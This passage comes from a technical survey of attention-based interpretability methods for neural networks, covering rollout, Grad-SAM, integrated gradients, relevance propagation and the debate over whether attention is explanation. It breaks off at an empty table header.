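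The numbers give little support for either conclusion. A model that assigns equal probability to all eight symbols has a loss and an entropy of ln 8, or 2.079, so the standard method's predictions were still almost uniform after 1,000 steps. It had closed about 9% of the gap between the uniform loss and the theoretical minimum, while the alternative had closed about 44%. The comparison mainly shows that a model learns faster early in training when some of its parameters have a learning rate ten times as high. Attributing the improvement to the values in particular would also require a run with the higher rate for every parameter, and another with the higher rate for the queries and keys.

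The derivation holds for small steps of plain gradient descent in one head, without residual connections or normalisation. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a small R doesn't necessarily lead to a small update. The R for one prompt is also only that prompt's contribution to training, and other prompts can outweigh it because they all share the same parameters. When Yang and colleagues updated their model only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated it on the high-probability tokens directly.

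### Why learned attention often falls on informative words

Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, attribute the link between attention and informative words to the order in which a model learns. At the start of training the attention weights are nearly uniform, so every word contributes to every prediction, and the model can learn which words tend to occur with which outputs. Once a word's value helps predict the correct output, attending more to that word reduces the loss, so training increases the attention weight on that word.

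They tested this on recurrent networks with attention, an older design that reads a text word by word. They first trained a network with its attention fixed at uniform weights and measured, for each position, the probability it assigned to the correct output when it attended to that position alone. They then trained a normal network and checked how often its most attended word was in the top 5% by this measure. This happened in 53% of cases for film reviews (5% by chance), 36% for German-to-English translation (7% by chance), and only 20% for a dataset of single sentences from film reviews (8% by chance). The network with uniform attention therefore predicted part of the attention pattern that the normal network would learn, but often missed the most attended word.

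The same measure also agreed with gradients. In the film reviews, the word with the largest gradient-based estimate of influence on the output ranked in the top 5% by the measure in 62% of cases. Attention and gradients can therefore pick out the same words because both reflect the associations learned early in training. Their agreement doesn't show that the attention weights caused the prediction.

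If attention depends on these associations, it should be hard to learn when they are missing. Snell and colleagues trained networks to copy permutations of the same 40 words. Every input contained all 40 words, so co-occurrence could not reveal which input word matched which output word. Some of the 20 runs failed to learn the task. When each sequence used 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60, all the runs succeeded. This is good evidence for their account, because they predicted the failure and the network was capable of copying in both cases.

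Attention doesn't always end up on the words that are most informative on their own. Snell and colleagues describe a row of three tokens and three possible outputs. The first token favours none of the outputs, so it gives the correct one a probability of 1/3. Each of the other two strongly favours a different wrong output and gives the correct one less than 1%. But when the head mixes those two equally, their errors cancel out and the correct output's probability reaches 86%, so the best attention ignores the first token. With equal initial weights, gradient descent lowers the first token's score and raises the other two from the start, because R measures how each token would change the current mixture.

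The result can also depend on how the model scales its scores. In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) analyse a classifier that uses each word's vector to compute both its attention score and its effect on the label. The score update contains the two factors derived above: the difference from the row's average and one minus the probability of the correct label. These factors raise the scores of both positive words, such as "superb", and negative ones, such as "dreadful".

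A further term arises because the same vector determines a word's sentiment and its attention score. When training makes "superb" more positive or "dreadful" more negative, it also shifts their attention scores in opposite directions. The model divides each score by a constant λ, which reduces the useful effect by a factor of λ² but this side effect only by a factor of λ. If λ is too large, "dreadful" may therefore receive little attention even though it is as informative as "superb". *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (2020) also finds that, in a simple classifier, each word that distinguishes the classes keeps a fixed relation throughout training between its embedding and the product of its key with the query.

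Information can also move to other positions before attention has settled. Snell and colleagues trained a recurrent network with uniform attention to detect whether a keyword appeared in a sequence of 40 words. Early in training, the keyword's position gave the strongest evidence for the correct answer. After long training, the last position did, because the network had learned to carry the information forward. A head that then learned to attend to the last position would be using the keyword, but a heat map of its attention would highlight whichever word came last.

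## Multiplying attention weights by their gradients

A heat map of one layer's attention can fail to show which word the content at a position came from, so attribution methods for transformers combine the attention maps of all layers. The simplest method uses only the attention weights, while most later methods first multiply the weights by their gradients.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces attention from a late layer back to the input tokens. Let A_l be the average of the attention matrices of all heads in layer l. Rollout mixes each A_l with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results:

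Ã_l = ½ A_l + ½ I

rollout = Ã_L Ã_{L−1} ⋯ Ã_1

The identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector past the attention layer. For example, suppose a model has two layers, and position p attends only to itself in the first and only to position i in the second. Position i attends only to position j in the first layer. For p's output, rollout assigns shares of 0.5 to p, 0.25 to i and 0.25 to j. A heat map of p's attention in the second layer alone would show only i.

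The calculation assumes that all heads matter equally, that attention and the residual connection always contribute half each, and that a share of attention equals the same share of information. It leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it gives the same map for every target. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's hidden vectors change.

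Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with this change, far above the 0.29 for raw attention in the final layer but only slightly above the 0.69 for raw attention in the first. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared final-layer attention and rollout with input gradients on 100 examples, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

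Abnar and Zuidema's models had no causal mask. They warn that with one, rollout favours the earliest tokens, because the first token can attend only to itself and so keeps any share it receives. Suppose every later position in a 12-layer model gives the first token 40% of its attention. Each layer then moves a fifth of the remaining share to the first token, so rollout assigns it 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. In a model with attention sinks, a rollout map may therefore show little except the sink. Abnar and Zuidema suggest adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

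### Averaging heads

Averaging attention weights across heads counts a head that attends to punctuation as much as one that determines the model's answer. Gradients can correct this. In the following example, two heads attend to three tokens of a film review, and the target is the logit for a positive review.

| | "superb" | "but" | "." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, head 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
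| Attention weights, head 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weight gradients, head 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Weight gradients, head 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of A | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average of A ⊙ G | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average of the positive part of A ⊙ G | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |

Raw attention ranks the full stop first, while the average of A ⊙ G over the two heads ranks "superb" first. If the logit is linear in the outputs of both heads, zeroing a token's weights in both lowers the logit by twice this average. The drop is 0.5 for "superb", 0.3 for "but" and 0 for the full stop, so the average of A ⊙ G correctly orders these tokens by their effect on the logit.

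The last row of the table replaces negative products with 0 before averaging, and it ranks "but" first. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, proposed a method that does this. It gives token j the score

r_j = (1 / LHn) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i a_ij ReLU(G_ij)

for a model with L layers and H heads per layer and a text of n tokens, where a_ij and G_ij belong to head h of layer l. The target is a class logit. Grad-SAM excludes special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] from the ranking, on the grounds that they make poor explanations.

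The sum counts attention to position j from every position and in every layer, without tracing where the content at position j came from.

### Integrating the gradient

A ⊙ G uses the slope at the current weights, and that slope can be 0 even when the head matters. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on values of 1 and 0, and the target is twice the head's output, capped at 1. The output is 0.8, so the target is at its cap and both weight gradients are 0.

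*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) deals with this by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights:

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

Here F(αA) is the target when the model multiplies the layer's attention weights by α. In the example, the slope is 2 as α rises from 0 to 0.625, where the output reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. The average slope is 1.25, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.8 gives 1, the full value of the target.

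By completeness, the attributions in a layer add up to F(A) − F(0), the change in the model's output from switching off attention in that layer. The method also uses the attributions to draw trees of the interactions between tokens. The intermediate points are artificial, though, because each row of αA sums to α instead of 1.

### Multiplying across layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined gradients with rollout in two papers. The method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) computes, for each head, a matrix P that divides the target among the attention weights. The procedure behind P is a form of relevance propagation, which a later part of this section explains. The method then multiplies P by the gradients, averages the positive part over heads and multiplies the layers together:

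Ā_l = mean over heads of (G ⊙ P)⁺

C = (I + Ā_L)(I + Ā_{L−1}) ⋯ (I + Ā_1)

The superscript + replaces negative entries with 0. Because P can have negative entries, a negative gradient multiplied by a negative relevance gives a positive product, which is kept as a positive contribution. For a classifier that predicts from [CLS], the [CLS] row of C holds the token scores.

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced P with the attention weights themselves:

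Ā_l = mean over heads of (A ⊙ G)⁺

Attention weights are never negative, so the matrix for each head is now the same as in Grad-SAM. But Grad-SAM adds the matrices up, whereas this method multiplies them across layers.

Multiplying these gradients across layers causes a problem that rollout doesn't have. The gradient at an early layer already includes every later route to the output, so multiplying it by a later layer's gradient counts the later part of the route twice. Suppose [CLS] takes content from position i in the second layer, position i took that content from position j in the first, and both links have an entry of 0.1 in Ā. Cutting either link would lower the logit by 0.1, yet C gives i a score of 0.1 and j a score of 0.01. Doubling the logit changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.04. The relative importance of two tokens therefore depends on the scale of the logit, which has no bearing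 on which token the model used.

Some models process text and images in separate streams and let one attend to the other, which requires a separate map for each pair of streams. Before combining these maps, Chefer and colleagues correct for small entries by rescaling the part of each row that attention has added, so that it sums to 1 and counts as much as the identity matrix. They don't rescale for attention within a single stream.

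They tested this version on DETR, a model that finds objects in images and draws boxes around them, by turning each map into an outline of the object. The outlines had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for an adaptation of their earlier method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. To get usable scores from any of the methods, they lowered the minimum overlap that counts as a match from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects. The test measures whether a map covers the object a person would outline, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

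### Discarding negative gradients

Barkan and colleagues observed that BERT has many attention weights close to 0 with negative gradients. Each product is tiny, but a text of 50 tokens has 7,200 entries per token across BERT's 144 heads, and the negative ones can together outweigh a few large positive ones. Keeping only the positive entries prevents this, but it also discards real opposing effects, as with "but" in the example, where one head cancels most of the other's effect.

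Another reason to discard negative entries is that multiplying across layers can turn two of them into a positive one. If the links from [CLS] to i and from i to j both have entries of −0.1, their product is +0.01, so the map shows j as supporting the answer even though cutting either link would raise the logit.

Zero is a questionable cutoff for discarding entries, however, because a bias shared by all the value vectors can turn a negative entry positive. Anyone who uses a loss as the target also has to reverse the gradient's sign before discarding entries.

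Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, compared three ways of treating the sign. They did this in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token:

positive: Ā_l = mean over heads of A ⊙ ReLU(G)

complete: Ā_l = mean over heads of A ⊙ G

absolute: Ā_l = mean over heads of A ⊙ |G|

As in the method of Chefer and colleagues, each version adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers together. The absolute version highlighted the same regions for every class, so it showed what the model had picked out of the image but not what supported a particular answer. In images of two animals, the complete version gave one animal positive scores and the other negative, with less background noise than the positive version. The positive version often gave some credit to the wrong animal as well.

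In images with only one object, the complete version failed to cover the object. Cui and colleagues think this is because the other 999 classes pull the gradient in many directions. But their target was a single logit, and the other 999 logits do not enter its derivative. The arbitrary zero point is another possible cause, because a component shared by all the patches could make the whole object positive or negative. The complete version did cover the object when they joined the image to a picture of another class, such as a zebra. To see which details within a single object favour one class over another, they changed the target to the difference between two logits, divided by the first logit.

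Their most useful result came from contrasting two logits. One photograph labelled "kite" (the bird of prey) shows a bald eagle, and the model classified it as one. When they contrasted the two classes, the map assigned the eagle's white head to "kite". They then looked through the training images for "kite" and found many bald eagles. The map had led them to a real labelling error, which anyone can confirm by looking at the images.

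Their other evidence is mostly heat maps for selected images. Their one quantitative comparison used 5,000 images, each joined to a picture of a zebra, and covered only the complete and positive versions. The two did about equally well when the researchers masked the highest-scoring patches first. When they masked the lowest-scoring patches first, the complete version did clearly better, and accuracy rose at the start. The test's design favours this outcome, because the complete version gives the zebra the lowest scores, so the researchers were masking the competing class first.

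### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the target and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back to the tokens. It aims to keep the total the same at every layer, which is called conservation. In a linear step, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. The division is harder in attention because attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input.

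In the earlier three-token row, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their gradients are 2, 2 and −1, and the head contributes 1.4 to the logit. Gradient times input assigns all 1.4 to the values. It also adds the product of the query and its gradient, which is Σ_j s_ij R_ij, and the same amount for the keys together. Each amount is about 0.35 for any scores that produce these weights, so the total is 2.1, though the head contributed only 1.4.

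Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to hold the attention weights constant in the backward pass. The head is then linear in its values, which receive 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2, the entries of A ⊙ G for this row. These add up to exactly 1.4, so the rule conserves the total, but it doesn't account for why the head attended where it did. A token that acts only through a query or a key receives nothing from this head. Neither does an attention sink with a value of 0, even if masking it would multiply the weights of all the other tokens.

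AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also passes relevance through the softmax. Where the model multiplies two such quantities, each receives half, as in GIM. If P_ij is the relevance that reaches a_ij, the score s_ij receives

s_ij (P_ij − a_ij Σ_k P_ik)

If P is A ⊙ G, the bracket equals the score gradient R_ij. The rule comes from replacing the softmax with its linear approximation at the current scores. The constant term in that approximation receives whatever the scores do not.

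| Treatment of attention | To the values | To the queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.40 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights held constant | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Relevance through the softmax | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The last rule assigns the remaining 0.53 to the constant term rather than to any token, so AttnLRP conserves the total only if that term is included. But it also credits tokens for their effect on the attention weights, which the rule with constant weights can't do. The equal split between weights and values is a convention that the model doesn't determine.

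Chefer and colleagues rescale relevances to conserve their total. They prove that standard propagation conserves the total when a model adds two signals, but not in general when it multiplies them. Even with addition, the relevances can be far larger than the result. If a residual connection adds 101 and −100 to get 1, their relevances are 101 and −100. Rescaling changes each to about 0.5, which keeps the total at 1 but gives a positive share to the signal that lowered the result. The rest of their method doesn't conserve the total anyway, because it multiplies the relevances by gradients and discards the negative products.

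### What each signal adds

Barkan and colleagues tested the parts of Grad-SAM separately on versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify news articles (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB). In one test, they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, 20% of each article or 30% of each review, and measured how well the model still classified the text. In the other, they masked the top 20% of tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. Higher scores are better in both tests.

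| Signal | News, tokens kept | Reviews, tokens kept | News, tokens masked | Reviews, tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| G | 0.792 | 0.715 | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Positive part of G | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.132 | 0.059 |
| A ⊙ G | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| A ⊙ positive part of G (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.140 | 0.065 |

Discarding the negative gradients made by far the largest difference when the top tokens were kept. After that step, multiplying by the attention weights raised the scores by only 0.010 and 0.003. The plain product A ⊙ G did worse than attention alone in the first test but slightly better in the second, so the two tests gave conflicting results on whether unfiltered gradients help.

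For news articles, Barkan and colleagues took the gradient of the correct class's logit, and the first test also scored the model against the correct class. Gradient-based methods therefore used information about the right answer that attention alone did not. Taking the gradient of the predicted class's logit would have made the comparison fairer.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that Grad-SAM outperforms the other methods, but attention from [CLS] did better in their test on news articles. Masking the tokens it selected lowered accuracy by 0.177, compared with 0.140 for Grad-SAM. Which rows of the attention matrix a method uses can therefore matter as much as whether it multiplies the weights by their gradients.

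Eggen and colleagues compared these choices on BERT classifiers by computing Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors according to what each adds to every possible group. For the version that uses only the [CLS] row, they note that the Shapley values are just the original entries, up to a constant factor. The comparison therefore shows directly what the gradients add to that row. The scores are for comprehensiveness, where higher is better:

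| Signal | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Full reviews (IMDb) | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, [CLS] row | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| A ⊙ positive part of G, [CLS] row | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| A ⊙ positive part of G, all rows (Grad-SAM) | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |

Multiplying by the gradients improved the [CLS] row by 66 to 77%. Adding the other rows removed most or all of that gain, probably because the classifier uses only the final vector at [CLS]. Grad-SAM scored below raw [CLS] attention on the full reviews.

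For images, the two papers by Chefer and colleagues used the same vision transformer and the same kind of test. They removed parts of each image in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, as a percentage. A good explanation gives a low value when the most relevant parts are removed first and a high value when the least relevant parts are removed first.

| Signal | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
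|---|---|---|
| A, last layer only | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| A ⊙ P | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| G ⊙ P | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| A ⊙ G | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The last three methods discard negative products and multiply across layers. Multiplying P by G instead of A improved both results by a little over one point. Replacing P with A in that product then changed the results by less than half a point, in opposite directions, which supports Chefer and colleagues' conclusion that relevance propagation is unnecessary here. Neither paper reports a version with gradients alone, so these results don't show how much the attention weights contribute.

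### Explaining models that read images and text

These methods have since spread to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, applied one to four open models that answer questions about charts. For a word at position q in the question, the map is

M_q = Σ_l Σ_h a_q ⊙ ReLU(∂y/∂a_q)

where a_q is row q of a head's attention matrix. They keep only the columns that correspond to image patches and draw the result over the chart. They also tried multiplying across layers, but found that adding the layers brought out more detail.

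When asked about the average internet speed in Japan, all four models linked the word "Japan" to its label on the chart. Only ChartGemma, which had been trained on chart questions, also linked the question to Japan's bar, and only ChartGemma answered correctly. Another question asked which city's metro had the most stations on a different chart. ChartGemma's map emphasised Shanghai, the correct answer, but the model answered "Beijing".

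Dong and Crisan think that in such cases the model finds the right part of the chart but fails to extract the answer, though they acknowledge that interpreting the maps can be "more of an art than a science". Their interpretation is hard to establish because their target is the sum of the highest logit at every input position, including the image and the question, and only the last position predicts the start of the answer. The map therefore mixes the connections behind "Beijing" with those behind many predictions that never appear in the answer. Using the logit of "Beijing" minus the logit of "Shanghai" as the target would test their interpretation more directly.

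Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, relied less on judging maps by eye. They generated images with up to 50 objects at known locations, produced heat maps from all the language model's layers, and calculated how much the highlighted areas overlapped with the objects. This lets them compare maps across thousands of images. High overlap doesn't establish that the model used the highlighted objects to count, so they also changed the attention weights on the image and measured the effect on its answers.

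## Comparing rankings and searching for alternative attention weights

Researchers were already changing attention weights by hand when *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gave two conditions that should hold if the weights explain a prediction. Words with large weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance, and replacing the weights with very different ones should change the prediction.

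Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector h_t, called a hidden state, at each word. One attention layer then mixes the hidden states, and the mixture determines the answer:

y = σ(θ · Σ_t a_t h_t)

Here θ contains learned parameters and σ turns the result into a probability. The hidden states serve as the values, and each text has a single row of attention weights. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained an averaging model, which replaces the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, so the hidden state at a word contains no information about the other words.

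They used seven datasets for sorting texts into two classes, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. The other tasks were answering questions about news articles (CNN) or short artificial stories (bAbI), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

### Rank correlations

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. One was a gradient with respect to each word. The other was leave-one-out, which deletes a word, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which checks every pair of words in a text:

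τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. At 0.4, the two rankings put 70% of the pairs in the same order. The table gives the mean τ between attention and each measure for some of the datasets, with a range where the classes differ.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
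|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

No dataset had a mean above 0.47 for the BiLSTM. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention agrees only weakly and inconsistently with standard measures of importance. They suspected the BiLSTM was responsible, because each of its hidden states can contain information from every word.

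Kendall's τ can be low even when two measures agree on the most important words. Suppose both put the same ten words at the top of a 100-word text, in the same order, but rank the other 90 at random. Only 945 of the 4,950 pairs involve a top word, so τ is about 0.19. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) makes this objection to the correlations. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged the problem, but pointed out that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much noise lowered the correlations. Jain and Wallace also cited the high correlations in the averaging model, which are weaker evidence because of how they calculated the gradient.

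### The gradient at fixed attention

Their gradient was neither the weight gradient G nor the score gradient R. Jain and Wallace differentiated the output with respect to the input words and cut the calculation at the attention module, so the attention weights stayed fixed. If e_t is the vector for word t and g is the derivative of the output with respect to the mixture of hidden states, their measure is

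importance of word t = |e_t · Σ_i a_i (∂h_i/∂e_t)ᵀ g|

This is the size of gradient times input, summed over every hidden state that the word affects. In an appendix they say they wanted to know how the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention on that word stays as shown in the heat map. The measure leaves out any effect a word has by changing the attention weights, which is the effect that R passes on.

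In the averaging model, word t affects only h_t, so the sum has one term and a_t is a factor in it. If the layer has no bias, the importance is exactly a_t |G_t|, the size of the word's entry in A ⊙ G. Jain and Wallace were therefore comparing the attention weights with a product that contains them, so a high correlation was likely from the start. Leave-one-out importance also depends on a_t in this model, because deleting a word is the same as masking it, and the effect of masking is roughly a_t times the gap.

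In a BiLSTM, the gradient can disagree with attention for a different reason. Suppose the network reads "superb film" and carries the information from "superb" forward, so that both hidden states equal 1 and neither depends on "film". The attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the target is the weighted sum of the hidden states.

| Measure | "superb" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.9 |
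| Weight gradient G | 1 | 1 |
| A ⊙ G | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score gradient R | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input at fixed attention | 1 | 0 |

Attention and the fixed-attention gradient rank the words in opposite orders, but both rankings are correct because the attention weights describe positions in the network and the gradient describes words in the text. A heat map that colours the word "film" would mislead a reader, so Jain and Wallace are right to warn against such maps. But a low correlation does not show that the weights misrepresent which hidden states the model used, and it does not directly measure how attention relates to G or R.

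Jain and Wallace note that leave-one-out, which doesn't cut the calculation, gives comparable results, so the cut is unlikely to be the main cause of the low correlations. But leave-one-out still measures the effect of words rather than positions. In the example, deleting "superb" would change both hidden states.

Later comparisons fit the idea that mixing between positions lowers the agreement. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* modified an LSTM to make its hidden states less alike, and the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients averaged 65% higher than in the ordinary LSTM. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) compared attention with the mutual information between each hidden state and the output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For a BiLSTM with the kind of attention that Jain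 and Wallace mainly used, the average correlation was 0.92. That figure comes from a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to highly attended words, so the two studies differ in how they calculate correlation as well as in what they compare attention with. A hidden state can also contain information about the output that the model doesn't use.

### Shuffling and replacing the weights

For their other test, Jain and Wallace kept a text's hidden states fixed and shuffled its attention weights 100 times. They recorded the median change in the output, which for two classes is the change in the predicted probability. Many predictions hardly moved, even for texts where one word had held a large share of the attention. Texts the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Jain and Wallace think a few words identify these patients so reliably that moving attention away from those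 words removes the evidence.

For each text, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For example, the JSD between the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is 0.37.

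For many texts, the search found alternative weights that differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative emphasised "was", while the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either is misleading.

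A confident prediction makes such alternatives easier to find. When the original probability is 0.01, the search may use any weights that keep it below 0.02, so the logit can take any value below about −3.9. When the original probability is 0.5, the logit has to stay within about 0.04 of 0. Some of the alternatives may therefore change the logit a lot without changing the probability much.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusions drawn from these alternative weights. They pointed out that a two-class classifier reduces the text to one number, while an average IMDb review has 179 attention weights. By the same count as for a transformer head, these weights can change in 177 independent directions without changing the logit.

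Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace separated the weights from the parameters that compute them. The search found new weights for each text separately, so there may be no single model that produces them all. They add that a heat map offers one explanation of a prediction, not necessarily the only one. Jain and Wallace concede in their final version that the model might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction can have several plausible explanations.

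### Weights that a model can learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that compare whole trained models. They retrained the BiLSTM with uniform attention to see whether a task needs attention at all. They also trained an adversary, a complete model that has to reproduce the base model's predictions with different attention weights. Its loss for each text is

(difference in predictions) − λ · (divergence between attention weights)

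where a larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. Finally, they used weights from one model as fixed guides for another, a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The results are F1 scores, which combine how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right.

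| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM, adversarial | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Word-by-word network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
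| Word-by-word network, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Uniform attention did nearly as well as learned attention on the review sentences. It also lost less than 0.01 on two sets of news and sports texts, which Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped, arguing that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. These small differences help explain why shuffling the attention weights changed so little on such tasks. But a network trained with uniform attention can adapt its hidden states, so the result doesn't show that the original network's predictions didn't depend on its attention weights. Jain and Wallace's warning still applies to heat maps from the original network.

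To measure how much attention varies without an adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the base model with eight random seeds. Its attention stayed much the same on the review sentences. It varied widely between seeds on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. A heat map that depends on the random seed is a poor guide to the evidence in the text, although two networks may have learned different ways to reach the same answer.

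On all four datasets, the word-by-word network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful. But a word can be useful to a second model without having affected the first one's answer, so this result doesn't show that the weights are faithful to the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM also processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so they can carry information about context that the word-by-word network could not obtain.

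An adversary's weights were much poorer guides on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary has lost some of what the base model learned. But its hidden states may have moved the information to other positions, as in "superb film". Its attention weights would then describe its own calculation correctly but be useless to a network that receives only the word at each position. The weights used as guides also came from adversaries with a larger λ than those in the table's third row, and on the diabetes dataset that adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690.

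The adversaries in the third row kept the original performance with an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 from the base model's attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise that pushing the attention further away reduced performance more than the text-by-text search suggested. On diabetes, reaching the maximum JSD lowered F1 to 0.645. On full film reviews, however, an adversary reached a JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum, with an F1 of 0.888, only 0.014 below the base model's. For that task, their own results support Jain and Wallace's claim that very different heat maps can accompany nearly the same predictions.

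*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes the trained adversary as a sign that attention isn't always a faithful explanation. The adversary shows that a model's attention can't be inferred from its predictions. But it doesn't show whether the base model's weights were faithful to the base model, because the two are different networks that may use different evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversaries should make anyone looking for one true explanation in the weights cautious, but don't affect work that aims only for plausible explanations.

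Transformers have since replaced these recurrent networks, and they have many heads and layers of attention instead of one row of weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes the comparison in the opposite direction, checking whether attention differs when outcomes differ. It examines a language model that is told not to produce a certain word but sometimes does. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both.

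Average attention therefore did not distinguish obedience from failure. But averaging over all heads could hide a head that matters. In a model with 1,000 heads, one head that moved all of its attention to the forbidden word would raise the average by only 0.001.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they acknowledged that nobody can say how strongly attention should correlate with them. Later papers still took closer agreement with such measures as a sign of more faithful attention. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested this practice by comparing attribution methods with one another as well as with attention.

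They used DistilBERT and a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's, on two sets of film reviews and three sets of sentence pairs. They used attention rollout from the final [CLS] token for DistilBERT and the raw attention weights for the BiLSTM. Besides integrated gradients, they tested four attribution methods. LIME masks words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, using integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The table gives the mean τ for full film reviews and for MNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

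| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, reviews | DistilBERT, reviews | BiLSTM, MNLI | DistilBERT, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
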